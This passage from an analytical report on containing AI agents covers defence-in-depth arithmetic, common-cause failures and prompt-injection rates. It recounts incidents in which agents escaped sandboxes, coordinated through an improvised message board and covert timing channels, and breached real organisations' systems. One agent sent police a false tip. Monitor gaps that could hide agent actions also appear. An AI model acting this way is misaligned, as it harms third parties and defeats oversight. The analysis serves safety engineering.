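A mainstream processor with a specified limit on timing leakage would settle much of the argument, if independent laboratories had tested it with programs written to communicate through timing. If a proof put the limit at zero, defenders of airtight containment could remove timing from their list of exceptions. If the limit were small but not zero, operators could work out how long each secret would take to leak. Neither Granite nor the time-protection work yet provides such a limit for a processor that runs several customers'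 programs at once, as processors in cloud data centers normally do.

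## Do several imperfect layers add up to a strong one?

Nobody can yet promise that every channel out of a shared machine is closed, so operators usually put more than one barrier between an untrusted program and the outside world. This approach, called defence in depth, arranges the barriers so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. Engineers who prefer to limit damage rely on it heavily, so they need to know how often all the barriers will fail together.

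### Five levels at a nuclear reactor

The term is military, but nuclear engineers have worked out the idea in great detail. They adopted it in the 1960s and early 1970s, according to *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* (Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud, 2017). They began with physical barriers around the radioactive material. A typical water-cooled reactor has four: the fuel itself, the cladding around it, the walls of the cooling system and the containment structure, which must meet a strict leak limit. Because an accident can damage these barriers, engineers added equipment and procedures to protect them.

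*Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (INSAG-10, 1996), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, arranges these protections in five levels, each of which comes into play if the one before it fails. The last column below is a rough translation for an AI agent in a sandbox and is not part of the nuclear scheme.

| Level | Purpose at a reactor | Main means | Rough equivalent for software |
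|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design, careful building and operation | A small, well-tested sandbox with few privileges |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control systems, limits and surveillance | Monitoring for unusual requests |
| 3 | Control the accidents that the designers planned for | Safety systems and accident procedures | An automatic cut-off |
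| 4 | Stop a severe accident from getting worse | Extra measures and accident management | Staff who shut down machines and cancel passwords |
| 5 | Reduce the harm from a release of radioactive material | Emergency response outside the plant | Warning the people whose data or systems are at risk |

INSAG-10 says that having several levels of defence doesn't justify running a reactor while one is missing. It also calls the independence of the levels a key element, because a fire, flood or earthquake can both cause an accident and disable the equipment for dealing with it.

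The best-known picture of layered protection is the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model. Each protection is a slice of cheese, the holes are its weaknesses, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends the model for managing AI risks and compares the layers with vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which is completely effective alone. But it expresses doubt that the model is sufficient, because the model concentrates on preventing accidents. Reason's model does not include an attacker who deliberately searches for a way through the holes.

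### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a program has to get through three layers, each of which fails once in a hundred attacks. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this multiplication as the claim behind layering, and adds that it needs correcting when the layers don't fail independently.

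It fails whenever there is a common-cause failure, one fault or event that defeats several layers at once. If the sandbox, the network filter and the monitor all run on the same kernel, for example, one kernel flaw may defeat all three. Reliability engineers usually allow for this with a "beta factor", as *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) notes. A simple version of the calculation is:

chance that all the layers fail = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)^*n*

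Here *p* is the chance that any one layer fails, *n* is the number of layers, and β (beta) is the share of a layer's failures that have a common cause. The term β*p* is the chance that a single event defeats every layer at once. The rest of the formula is the chance that all *n* layers fail separately. If a tenth of the failures have a common cause, the chance that three layers all fail is 0.001 + 0.009³, or about one in a thousand. That is a thousand times higher than the result of multiplying the three layers' failure chances together.

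| Layers, each failing once in 100 | No common causes | 1% of failures have a common cause | 10% of failures have a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 900 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

In the last column, the second layer provides nearly all the benefit that extra layers can. The third helps slightly and the next two hardly at all, because no number of layers can bring the total below β*p*. An engineer who already has three layers would do better to look for what they share than to add a fourth.

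The formula simplifies by giving every layer the same failure rate and assuming that a common cause defeats all of them, when many would defeat only two out of three. β is also rarely more than an informed guess. INSAG-10 lists common causes, software reliability and some kinds of human error among the factors that are hard to include in a probability calculation, and recommends that designers limit their influence instead.

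Layers have one advantage over a single excellent barrier, which is that each layer's reliability is easier to measure. If a barrier fails once in a hundred attacks, a few hundred tests will give a fair idea of its failure rate, but nobody can easily confirm a rate of one in a million. INSAG-10 makes this argument for reactors. With several independent levels, each part needs only moderate reliability, which engineers can check against past experience. They still have to show that the levels are independent, though, and joint failures may be as rare, and so as hard to measure, as failures of the single excellent barrier. For software that must be extremely reliable, Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence.

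### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

However, experiments can show that an assumption of independence is false. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested a method in which several people write the same program separately, and the computer runs every version and takes the majority answer. The method was supposed to make software very reliable because different programmers would make different mistakes.

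Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to read radar reflections and decide whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students had instructions not to discuss the work, and the researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

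Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the cases, and eight failed together on two of them. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on only about 127 cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

Some pairs of programs failed together far more often than these totals suggest. One program from Virginia failed 323 times and one from Irvine failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together. But the Irvine program failed in all 323 cases where the Virginia program failed. Anyone who assumed independence and installed the Virginia program as a backup for the Irvine one would have expected it to miss about one in 3,000 of the Irvine program's errors, but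 it would have missed about one in three.

Roughly half of the faults affected more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot about 180. Knight and Leveson attributed this to a poor understanding of geometry, not to unclear instructions. They concluded that separate versions can still improve reliability, but perhaps by less than they would if they failed independently, and that a different programming task might give different results.

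Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. The 48 programs that passed the entry tests came from five agent systems and used three programming languages, but they failed together on 429 cases. About 115 would be expected if their failures were independent. Many agents made the same mistake about the smallest circle that can enclose three points.

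Majority voting still helped. On average, a single program failed 387 times and a group of three failed 131 times. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times on its own. Voting could not correct mistakes that two members shared. The worst groups still failed 419 times because two of their three programs were wrong on the same 419 cases.

These figures don't carry over directly to containment, because a majority vote of three goes wrong when two members fail, while a stack of barriers fails only when all of them do. But the reason for the shared failures does carry over, since some cases are harder than others for everybody. Suppose that three layers always stop the same 98 out of every 100 attacks, and each has an even chance of missing each of the other two. Each layer misses 1 per cent on average, and no single event disables them all. Yet all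 three miss one in eight of the attacks that are hard to stop, which is one attack in 400 overall. An attacker who knows which attacks are hard to stop will use only those, and will get through one time in eight.

Some evidence suggests that AI safeguards behave like this. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* describes an earlier study of seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. Every pair of defences that the researchers could compare tended to miss the same attacks, and more attacks got past the whole stack than multiplication predicted. When the researchers compared attacks of similar difficulty, almost all of this association disappeared. The study covered one stack protecting one model, so the size of the effect may not be typical.

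Using AI to build the layers could make them more alike. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers a company where similar models write the software, defend it and test it. A flaw that such models tend to overlook can pass all three stages. The paper also cites evidence that different models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable.

### A hundred attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. The earlier formula for repeated runs, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, also applies to independent attempts, where *p* is now the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

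In May 2026 Anthropic published figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time on single attempts and about 5 to 6 per cent after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker can learn from earlier failures. If 100 independent attempts each had a 0.1 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed 9.5 per cent of the time (1 − 0.999^100).

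Rounding could explain the odd result that attackers who can learn do worse than the formula predicts. A true rate of 0.055 per cent for single attempts would round to 0.1 per cent, and a hundred independent attempts at that rate would include a success 5.4 per cent of the time. Alternatively, some targets may be much weaker than others. If 7 per cent of the test scenarios were vulnerable, with a 1-in-70 chance of success per attempt, and the rest were unbreakable, single attempts would succeed 0.1 per cent of the time on average, and a hundred attempts would succeed in 5.3 per cent of the scenarios.

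Both explanations fit the published figures, but they predict very different results for an attacker who keeps trying. Under the first, the chance of success within a thousand attempts is 42 per cent, while under the second it never exceeds 7 per cent, however many attempts are made. An operator who wants to know how a defence will hold up over a thousand attempts therefore has to test it that many times, on many different targets.

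Both of Anthropic's figures describe one model facing one collection of attacks. They would rise with cleverer attacks and fall with better training. The rate also depends on how an attack reaches the model. The prompt that Anthropic's testers sent through an employee in February worked 24 times out of 25.

Repeated attempts also give the defender more chances to notice. Suppose that each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, that monitoring catches one failed attempt in twenty, and that the operators then shut the attacker out for good. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

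*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*) = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05), or about 2 per cent,

where *d* is the chance of catching a failed attempt. The figure stays at 2 per cent however patient the attacker is. Even a rather poor monitor can therefore be worth more than another filter, provided that the attacker can't simply come back under a new name or practise on a private copy of the system.

### When another layer makes things worse

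Some critics think an extra layer can even make a system less safe. The sociologist Charles Perrow concluded from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant that certain technologies make accidents inevitable. Their parts interact in ways nobody has foreseen, and trouble spreads before the operators can work out what is wrong. Backup equipment adds parts and interactions, so it can help cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent.

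Scott Sagan extended this criticism to people in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, a 2004 article about the rush to add guards at American nuclear sites after the September 2001 attacks. He gave three reasons why more guards might reduce security. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan explains these reasons and tests them in a computer simulation.

One problem is that each added layer may bring its own way of destroying the whole system. An extra guard may be working for terrorists, just as an extra aircraft engine may catch fire. Suppose that an aircraft can fly on any one engine, that each engine stops on one flight in a thousand, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of catching fire and destroying the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of disaster is about 3 in a million. With four, it is about 4 in a million, because the extra fire risk outweighs the benefit of the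 spare engines.

Security software can be that kind of engine, since it often has wide access to the system it protects. Even an investigation can create a new danger. After the February test, Anthropic's staff posted the working prompt in the company's chat system to discuss it, and somebody pointed out that some internal AI agents read the chat. The staff added a marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

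Sagan's second reason was that people make less effort when they think somebody else will do the job. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that this happened with NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed it, but it crashed, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down. Norman himself adds that the most dedicated workers will defeat any protection that keeps them from their work, for example by propping open a locked door.

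The remaining reason is overcompensation, where people who feel safer take more risks. Anthropic says that a tight boundary allows operators to relax their oversight, and it supplies a container in which Claude Code can run unattended. This may be a good trade, but the operator has replaced supervision with containment, so a calculation that still counts supervision as a layer is wrong.

Sagan illustrated the loss of effort with a model in which a single guard is 75 per cent effective and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. A force of two is then 84 per cent effective, and a force of six is useless. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, instead assumed that each extra guard multiplies every guard's effectiveness by 0.85. The force then improves up to five guards, when it is about 92 per cent effective, and slowly declines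 beyond that. Nobody had data to choose between the two models, though Bunn thought his more plausible because many sites employ large numbers of guards. He also pointed out that a larger force makes it possible to require that nobody does a critical job alone, which reduces the danger from a single traitor.

Ghaffarzadegan's simulation supported Sagan's claims about traitors and loss of effort. Overcompensation did not make security worse by itself, but it left the system more exposed to traitors. Some of the harm arises because the simulation assumes that the capacity to supervise guards stays fixed as their number grows, so the result is a good argument for hiring supervisors along with guards.

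Bunn's reading seems right. Sagan warned that extra layers can backfire but didn't show that they usually do. Bunn proposed testing for this at each site with mock attacks, which American nuclear sites already had to undergo. Anyone who runs a sandbox can also test it this way.

### Testing a layer as if the others had failed

Engineers who accept these criticisms still use layers, but they choose more carefully which ones to combine. INSAG-10 recommends keeping duplicate equipment physically apart, so that one fire can't reach all of it, and using different designs, so that they don't all contain the same mistake. For a sandbox, this could mean running the network filter and the monitor on another machine, with different software and administrators.

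Different kinds of layer may still depend on one another. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* points out that the barriers around a nuclear site are not independent layers, because they only detect or delay an intruder, and somebody has to respond. The same applies to software when a monitor raises an alarm, a person reads it and a switch stops the program. These three parts make up only one layer, because all of them have to work. If each fails once in a hundred times, the layer fails about three times in a hundred.

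Operators can also avoid assuming independence at all. For any three layers A, B and C,

chance that all fail = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed) × P(C fails, given that A and B have failed).

This is true whatever the layers have in common. For Knight and Leveson's pair of programs, it means using one in three for the backup instead of one in 3,000. For a sandbox, it means testing each outer layer on the assumption that the layers inside it have already failed. For example, testers start with full control of the virtual machine and see what they can still reach, so they can attack the network filter without having to break out of the virtual machine first.

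Anthropic described six main isolation mechanisms for Claude Cowork's virtual machine. Four of them depend on the virtual machine's own kernel, so an agent that took complete control of the kernel could defeat them. The other two work from outside the virtual machine and would survive. Against a program that can take over the kernel, Cowork therefore has two layers rather than six. Anthropic deliberately designed it that way and kept the inner four simple.

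The same rule applies when one of the layers is the model's own good behaviour. A well-trained model seldom tries to escape, so its sandbox may go for years without a breach. If the training fails and the model starts trying to get out, the sandbox faces a determined attack for the first time, and its record doesn't show whether it will hold. The operators therefore have to test the sandbox against a model that is trying to escape, or against people playing that role.

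If 300 well-chosen attacks on a layer all fail, the layer's failure rate is probably below 1 per cent. Testing three layers this way would take 900 attacks, while establishing a combined failure rate of one in a million directly would take about three million. But this works only if the test attacks resemble the real ones. Bunn points out that terrorists are harder to plan for than natural hazards because they may think of something the designers didn't.

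A very capable program would make that problem worse, because its ability would be a common cause of failure. A network filter and a human reviewer are very different layers, and few human attackers are equally good at finding flaws in code and persuading people. A program that was better than its testers at both could defeat both layers, and the 900 tests would have measured only what the testers could do.

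## Why isolation has failed in practice, and what disconnection costs

When a program escapes, people who favour limiting damage see more evidence that barriers fail. Defenders of airtight containment can reply that nobody had built an airtight barrier in the first place. Who has the better case depends largely on the kind of weakness behind the escape:

- With a design flaw, the boundary works as its designers planned, but the plan leaves a way across.
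- A software flaw is a bug in a mechanism that would otherwise have held.
- With a misconfiguration, the mechanism is sound but somebody has set it up wrongly.
- In a failed response, there are signs of trouble, but people or automatic controls don't act on them in time.

Most real cases combine two or three of these.

### The air gap at Natanz

In 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a malicious program that had sabotaged the centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz in Iran. Most analysts believe that the United States and Israel created it, though neither government has officially confirmed it. The plant's control systems had no connection to the internet, but engineers and contractors had to bring in software and data, and Stuxnet could travel on the USB sticks and laptops they carried. It is commonly estimated to have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. It also spread to around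 100,000 other computers.

The Natanz breach was mainly a failure to keep an intruder out. It matters for containment because anything people carry in can also carry something out. The air gap stopped all network traffic, as intended, but its design was flawed because it took too little account of people.

The plant could have banned everything portable, but that would have made it much harder to run, because nobody could have updated the control systems. It could have inspected each item instead, but the inspectors would have had to recognise a program that nobody had seen before.

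### Repairs that arrive late

Operators leave even known software flaws open. Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured how quickly repairs reached the users of five sandbox products. Each product is built around an engine, the software that does the isolating. When the discoverer of a flaw and the engine's developers agree on a date for announcing it, the developers typically publish the repair that day. The product's makers then have to adopt the new version of the engine, which took them from zero days to more than 471.

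| Product | How new versions of the engine reached users, as of May 2026 |
|---|---|
| gVisor | The product is the engine, so users get them directly |
| Daytona | The standard installation included the recent repairs |
| microsandbox | The makers adopted a new version every one to three months |
| E2B, on the customer's own machines | The default version had not changed for 399 days |
| Arrakis | The version had not changed since February 2025 |

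E2B also runs a cloud service, whose customers can't see which version they are using. Daytona's users can miss repairs too, if they ignore its instructions and install the engine from the software archive of Ubuntu, a version of Linux. Ubuntu's maintainers decided not to repair three flaws from November 2025 in that copy, because adapting the repairs would have required too many changes.

An old version is dangerous only if somebody has since found a serious flaw in it. Even then, an escape through a flaw that the engine's developers had repaired a year earlier would be weak evidence about whether airtight isolation is possible. Prompt repairs don't make a product airtight either, because the count of days starts when the developers announce a flaw. Copy Fail had been in the Linux kernel for nearly a decade before it was announced.

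### OpenAI's agents reach Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could break into computers. The agents ran without the usual safety guardrails because OpenAI intended them to stay inside a sandbox, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Some found ways to reach the internet and told others how, using a message board they had improvised on a shared service.

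On 4 July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, blocked one known weakness and removed exposed passwords and keys. It later rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board, and resumed the tests. On 21 July it disclosed that its agents had broken out through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

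Besides the unknown software bug, the design was flawed, because agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart shared a service through which they could cooperate. The response also failed. The outage had given OpenAI reason to look closely at what its agents were doing, but it resumed the tests after partial repairs. In its technical report, OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

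OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, which would have left plenty of time to stop them. But OpenAI knew about this attack when it expanded its monitoring, so the replay is weaker evidence that the system would catch the next one. The replay also couldn't test whether people would have acted on the alarm.

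### An open connection at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar incidents in its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude reached the internet and then broke into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

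Claude didn't have to escape, because the test machines had been connected to the internet all along. This was the result of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access and that everything it could see was part of a simulation. Claude was supposed to break into a fictional company's computers, but it broke into real ones instead, using basic weaknesses such as poor passwords.

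In one incident, the software reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In the second, it published a malicious program, which ran on 15 real systems before the hosting site removed it about an hour later. In the third, it scanned about 9,000 possible targets before breaking into one company's application.

This was a misconfiguration, and Anthropic says that carefully checking every path to the internet before the tests could have prevented it. It also went unnoticed for up to three months. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had contacted by 30 July had detected the intrusion. Spot checks would probably not have helped, because only about one run in 23,500 went wrong. A reviewer who read a thousand random runs would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing one of the six.

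The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but persuaded itself that it was not. The newest, an internal research model, stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from these three cases because they were not a controlled comparison.

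The false instructions also weakened a second layer of protection. A well-trained model might refuse to attack a stranger's computer, but it has no reason to refuse if it believes the computer is imaginary. The misunderstanding with Irregular left the sandbox's connection open and also led Anthropic to tell Claude that there wasn't one, which took away much of Claude's reason to be careful. This was a common-cause failure, in which one mistake undermined both layers.

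### An alarm in 15 minutes, a stop in two and a half hours

By September, OpenAI had replaced its most advanced models' live internet access during training with an "offline world", a stored copy of part of the web. A model found a way out of it on 20 September, according to the company's statement, which ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces.

Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that the model had to identify the author of a blog post from clues, and its search tool wasn't finding anything useful. A misconfigured network service gave it limited access to the real internet, which it used to send questions to a public chatbot.

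The monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and according to Business Today, a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run was supposed to stop automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours later. In August, OpenAI had set a 30-minute limit for checking sufficiently serious alerts. If this alert qualified, the run continued for about two hours too long.

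The harm seems to have been slight, since the model only asked a chatbot some questions. A program stealing data could have done much more damage in two and a half hours. The stopping system OpenAI announced in November should prevent this kind of delay once somebody decides to stop a run.

OpenAI blocked the route at two independent layers and decided not to resume training that model. It also paused the training of its other advanced models until 1 October.

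### Not built, or not buildable?

Ordinary precautions could have prevented or shortened most of these failures.

| Case | Kinds of weakness | Precaution that would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz | Design flaw | Much stricter control of what people carried in |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Software flaw, design flaw, failed response | No shared service, and no more tests until staff had explained the outage |
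| Anthropic's three organisations | Misconfiguration, failed response | A check of the connections beforehand, and live monitoring |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Misconfiguration, failed response | A check of the settings, and a tested automatic stop |

None of these cases shows that airtight containment is impossible, because as far as anyone has reported, no program got through a boundary that engineers had proved sound. The unknown flaw in OpenAI's sandbox comes closest to supporting the sceptics, since no checklist would have revealed it, but that sandbox was ordinary, unverified software.

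The misconfigurations weaken the case for airtight containment because a proof about a kernel doesn't cover its settings, which keep changing. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) cites an unnamed OpenAI security engineer who described thousands of researchers building, altering and testing training environments that need many different tools and resources. Somebody will occasionally make a mistake. OpenAI's September failure came only two months after the Hugging Face incident, when the company was already on alert and had spent heavily on security.

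*OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, an article on the technology site Lowyat.NET, reports that the same engineer considers sandboxing harder than it sounds but still tractable. But on 6 November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* that another OpenAI research model had tried to get past its sandbox's network limits.

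### Two companies disconnect

Anthropic extended its review beyond cybersecurity and found problems in tests where it had deliberately given Claude access to the live web. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, one model hit an error while using a university's analysis tool, found a flaw in the server and exploited it to finish the calculation. Another sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody acted on it. Anthropic discovered the incident more than two months later, a delay the department called "unacceptable".

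Anthropic had authorised the access, so these were not escapes. The design flaw was the same one that led to the leak from Claude Cowork, but here Claude could also use functions that a site had left open by mistake.

On 9 October Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company also tested new blocking tools, which blocked every case it had found. The test was necessary but not hard, since Anthropic already knew what the tools had to stop.

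One of Anthropic's cases is a good argument for disconnecting. An unreleased model was meant to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form instead. A model that can reach both a copy and the original may use the original when the copy is unavailable. If the model had been offline, the exercise would have failed, but the model couldn't have submitted the real form.

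OpenAI announced its own policy on 23 October, though it was already training its models offline when the September breach happened. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the agents keep their browsers and coding tools, but use them on stored web pages and may communicate only with authorised agents. OpenAI considers live internet access unnecessary for training and most evaluation. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat*, the company now wants the boundary to hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it".

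The offline world is not an air gap, because staff have to run the experiments from outside and the monitoring system has to send its findings somewhere. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI removed many of its outside connections but kept some for performance measurements, activity logs and checks on users' identity. Isolation therefore conflicts with monitoring, since an operator who wants a quick alarm has to leave a connection open for it.

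### Agents sent to break out

During the September pause, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to look for weaknesses in its research environments, a practice called red-teaming. The agents ran on the OpenAI models that were best at finding security flaws. They worked on isolated copies of the company's infrastructure, with access to its code and details of its settings. OpenAI told them to try to reach an outside server, cross internal security boundaries or communicate with agents they were meant to be isolated from.

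TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the campaign used hundreds of billions of tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes. That much text would fill a million or more novels.

The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways out of virtual machines. Some also signaled to one another through the timing of shared processors, the kind of covert channel that time protection is meant to close. According to Business Standard, the agents found flaws in almost every one of the services that OpenAI had kept connected, and these flaws gave them limited forms of internet access.

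One discovery was a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version. As with some of the sandbox products, the fix existed for months without reaching the people who needed it.

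According to OpenAI's statement in ETV Bharat, the agents found no way onto the internet that was both easy to use and able to escape the company's monitoring. This doesn't rule out a route that takes great effort or one that sets off an alarm. The September model set off an alarm within 15 minutes and still had access to the internet for more than two hours.

The campaign is still better evidence than the system's ordinary record, because the agents were trying to get out and knew how the defences worked. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they found and contributed fixes to several widely used programs, including the Linux kernel and gVisor. It has set aside computing power to repeat the exercise continuously, and acknowledges that more capable models may find weaknesses these agents missed.

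### What outsiders checked

Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI itself, but METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit groups that study AI safety, examined part of its defences. Each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August, who had access to internal code, documents and some of the technical staff.

The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* adds that two settings could have switched off monitoring for new agents. The evaluators also estimated that only 75 to 94 per cent of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. An agent whose traffic fell in the remaining 6 to 25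 per cent could have misbehaved without triggering any alarm.

OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. They assessed the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, two months before the red-team campaign, so their review provides no evidence about the offline boundary. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The company could remove sensitive passages from that summary, and the two groups could not independently reveal what it had removed.

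### The price of disconnecting

The first loss is **realism**, because a stored web page doesn't respond as a live site does unless somebody simulates the site. Developers also lose a chance to see how a model behaves when its actions have real effects. If Anthropic had run all its tests offline, it might not have learned that Claude would send an invented tip to the police until a customer's agent did it. Anthropic has called for a broader discussion of how to weigh the realism of live access against the risk.

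The engineering is slow and expensive. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that stronger isolation has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's engineers had to review the paused research jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. By mid-August, many jobs using its new Astra model were still waiting.

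OpenAI also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks that summer, and for another 11 days after the September breach. Its monitoring also takes computing power, roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored models use.

A true air gap would be much more disruptive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. According to InfoCom, he also doubted that the extra security would justify the burden for a company that did this alone while its competitors could carry on working from their offices.

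Adler's objection is strong on the drawbacks of an air gap but less convincing on its benefits. The red-team agents found flaws in almost all the connections OpenAI had kept, and an air gap would remove those connections. But researchers working inside the data centre would still bring in code and take out results, much as the engineers did at Natanz. The monitoring staff would also have to work inside, or they would learn of an alarm only when somebody came out to tell them.

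### Who pays for the delay

Others, including OpenAI, think that safer development is worth the time it takes. On 18 November, OpenAI confirmed the offline policy and said that its new requirements slow model releases but give it greater confidence to proceed safely. The company makes money by releasing models, so it has little reason to exaggerate its willingness to wait, but after such a public failure it has reason to sound careful.

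The better argument for delay is that OpenAI itself pays for the engineering and loses weeks when it disconnects a model, while much of the harm from failed containment falls on people who never agreed to take part. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore tend to disconnect too little.

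This doesn't justify every further precaution. The offline copy removes most of the model's ordinary contact with strangers' computers, and OpenAI can still train and test its models. An air gap would add protection against flaws in the few remaining connections, but with the drawbacks Adler describes. Whether the protection outweighs them depends on how often something escapes through such flaws and how much damage follows. No company has published good figures for either.

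OpenAI plans to stay offline until better safeguards justify broader access, but Engadget notes that it hasn't explained what those safeguards would be. Until it does, outsiders can't tell how long the delay will last or whether the company would be reconnecting too soon.

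## How containment standards are set for pathogens, reactors and samples from Mars

AI companies can't easily judge how much isolation is enough, because they lack good figures for escapes and the damage they cause. Biologists, nuclear engineers and space agencies have had to answer a similar question about germs, radioactive gas and Martian dust. Some of their standards rest on much more reasoning than others.

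### Four levels of laboratory

American laboratories that handle dangerous microbes follow a government manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) first published in 1984. The current sixth edition dates from 2020. The manual describes four biosafety levels, which Anthropic later used as a model for its AI safety levels.

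| Level | Typical microbes | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Well understood, and not known to make healthy adults ill regularly | Trained staff and standard practice at an open bench | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* |
| 2 | Moderately hazardous | Restricted access, and safety cabinets for work that makes sprays or splashes | *Salmonella* |
| 3 | Able to cause serious or fatal disease when somebody breathes them in | All open work in cabinets, two sets of doors, and air that flows inwards | The tuberculosis bacterium |
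| 4 | Often fatal, usually without a vaccine or treatment | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply | Ebola virus |

Each level combines working practices, safety equipment and the design of the rooms. A laboratory chooses its level through a risk assessment of the microbe, the planned procedures and the people doing them. The World Health Organization also sorts microbes into four risk groups, but these describe the organism, not the room. HIV, for instance, belongs to a high risk group, yet hospitals can test ordinary blood samples for it at level 2 because the test doesn't involve growing the virus in quantity. When nobody knows what a deadly new microbe can do, laboratories put it in the highest group until they learn more.

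A laboratory complies with the manual by having the specified equipment and following the specified procedures, and inspectors can check both. For example, technicians must test and certify each safety cabinet at least once a year. The manual sets no maximum probability of escape. It is advisory, but its 2009 edition acknowledged that some laws and regulations make compliance compulsory.

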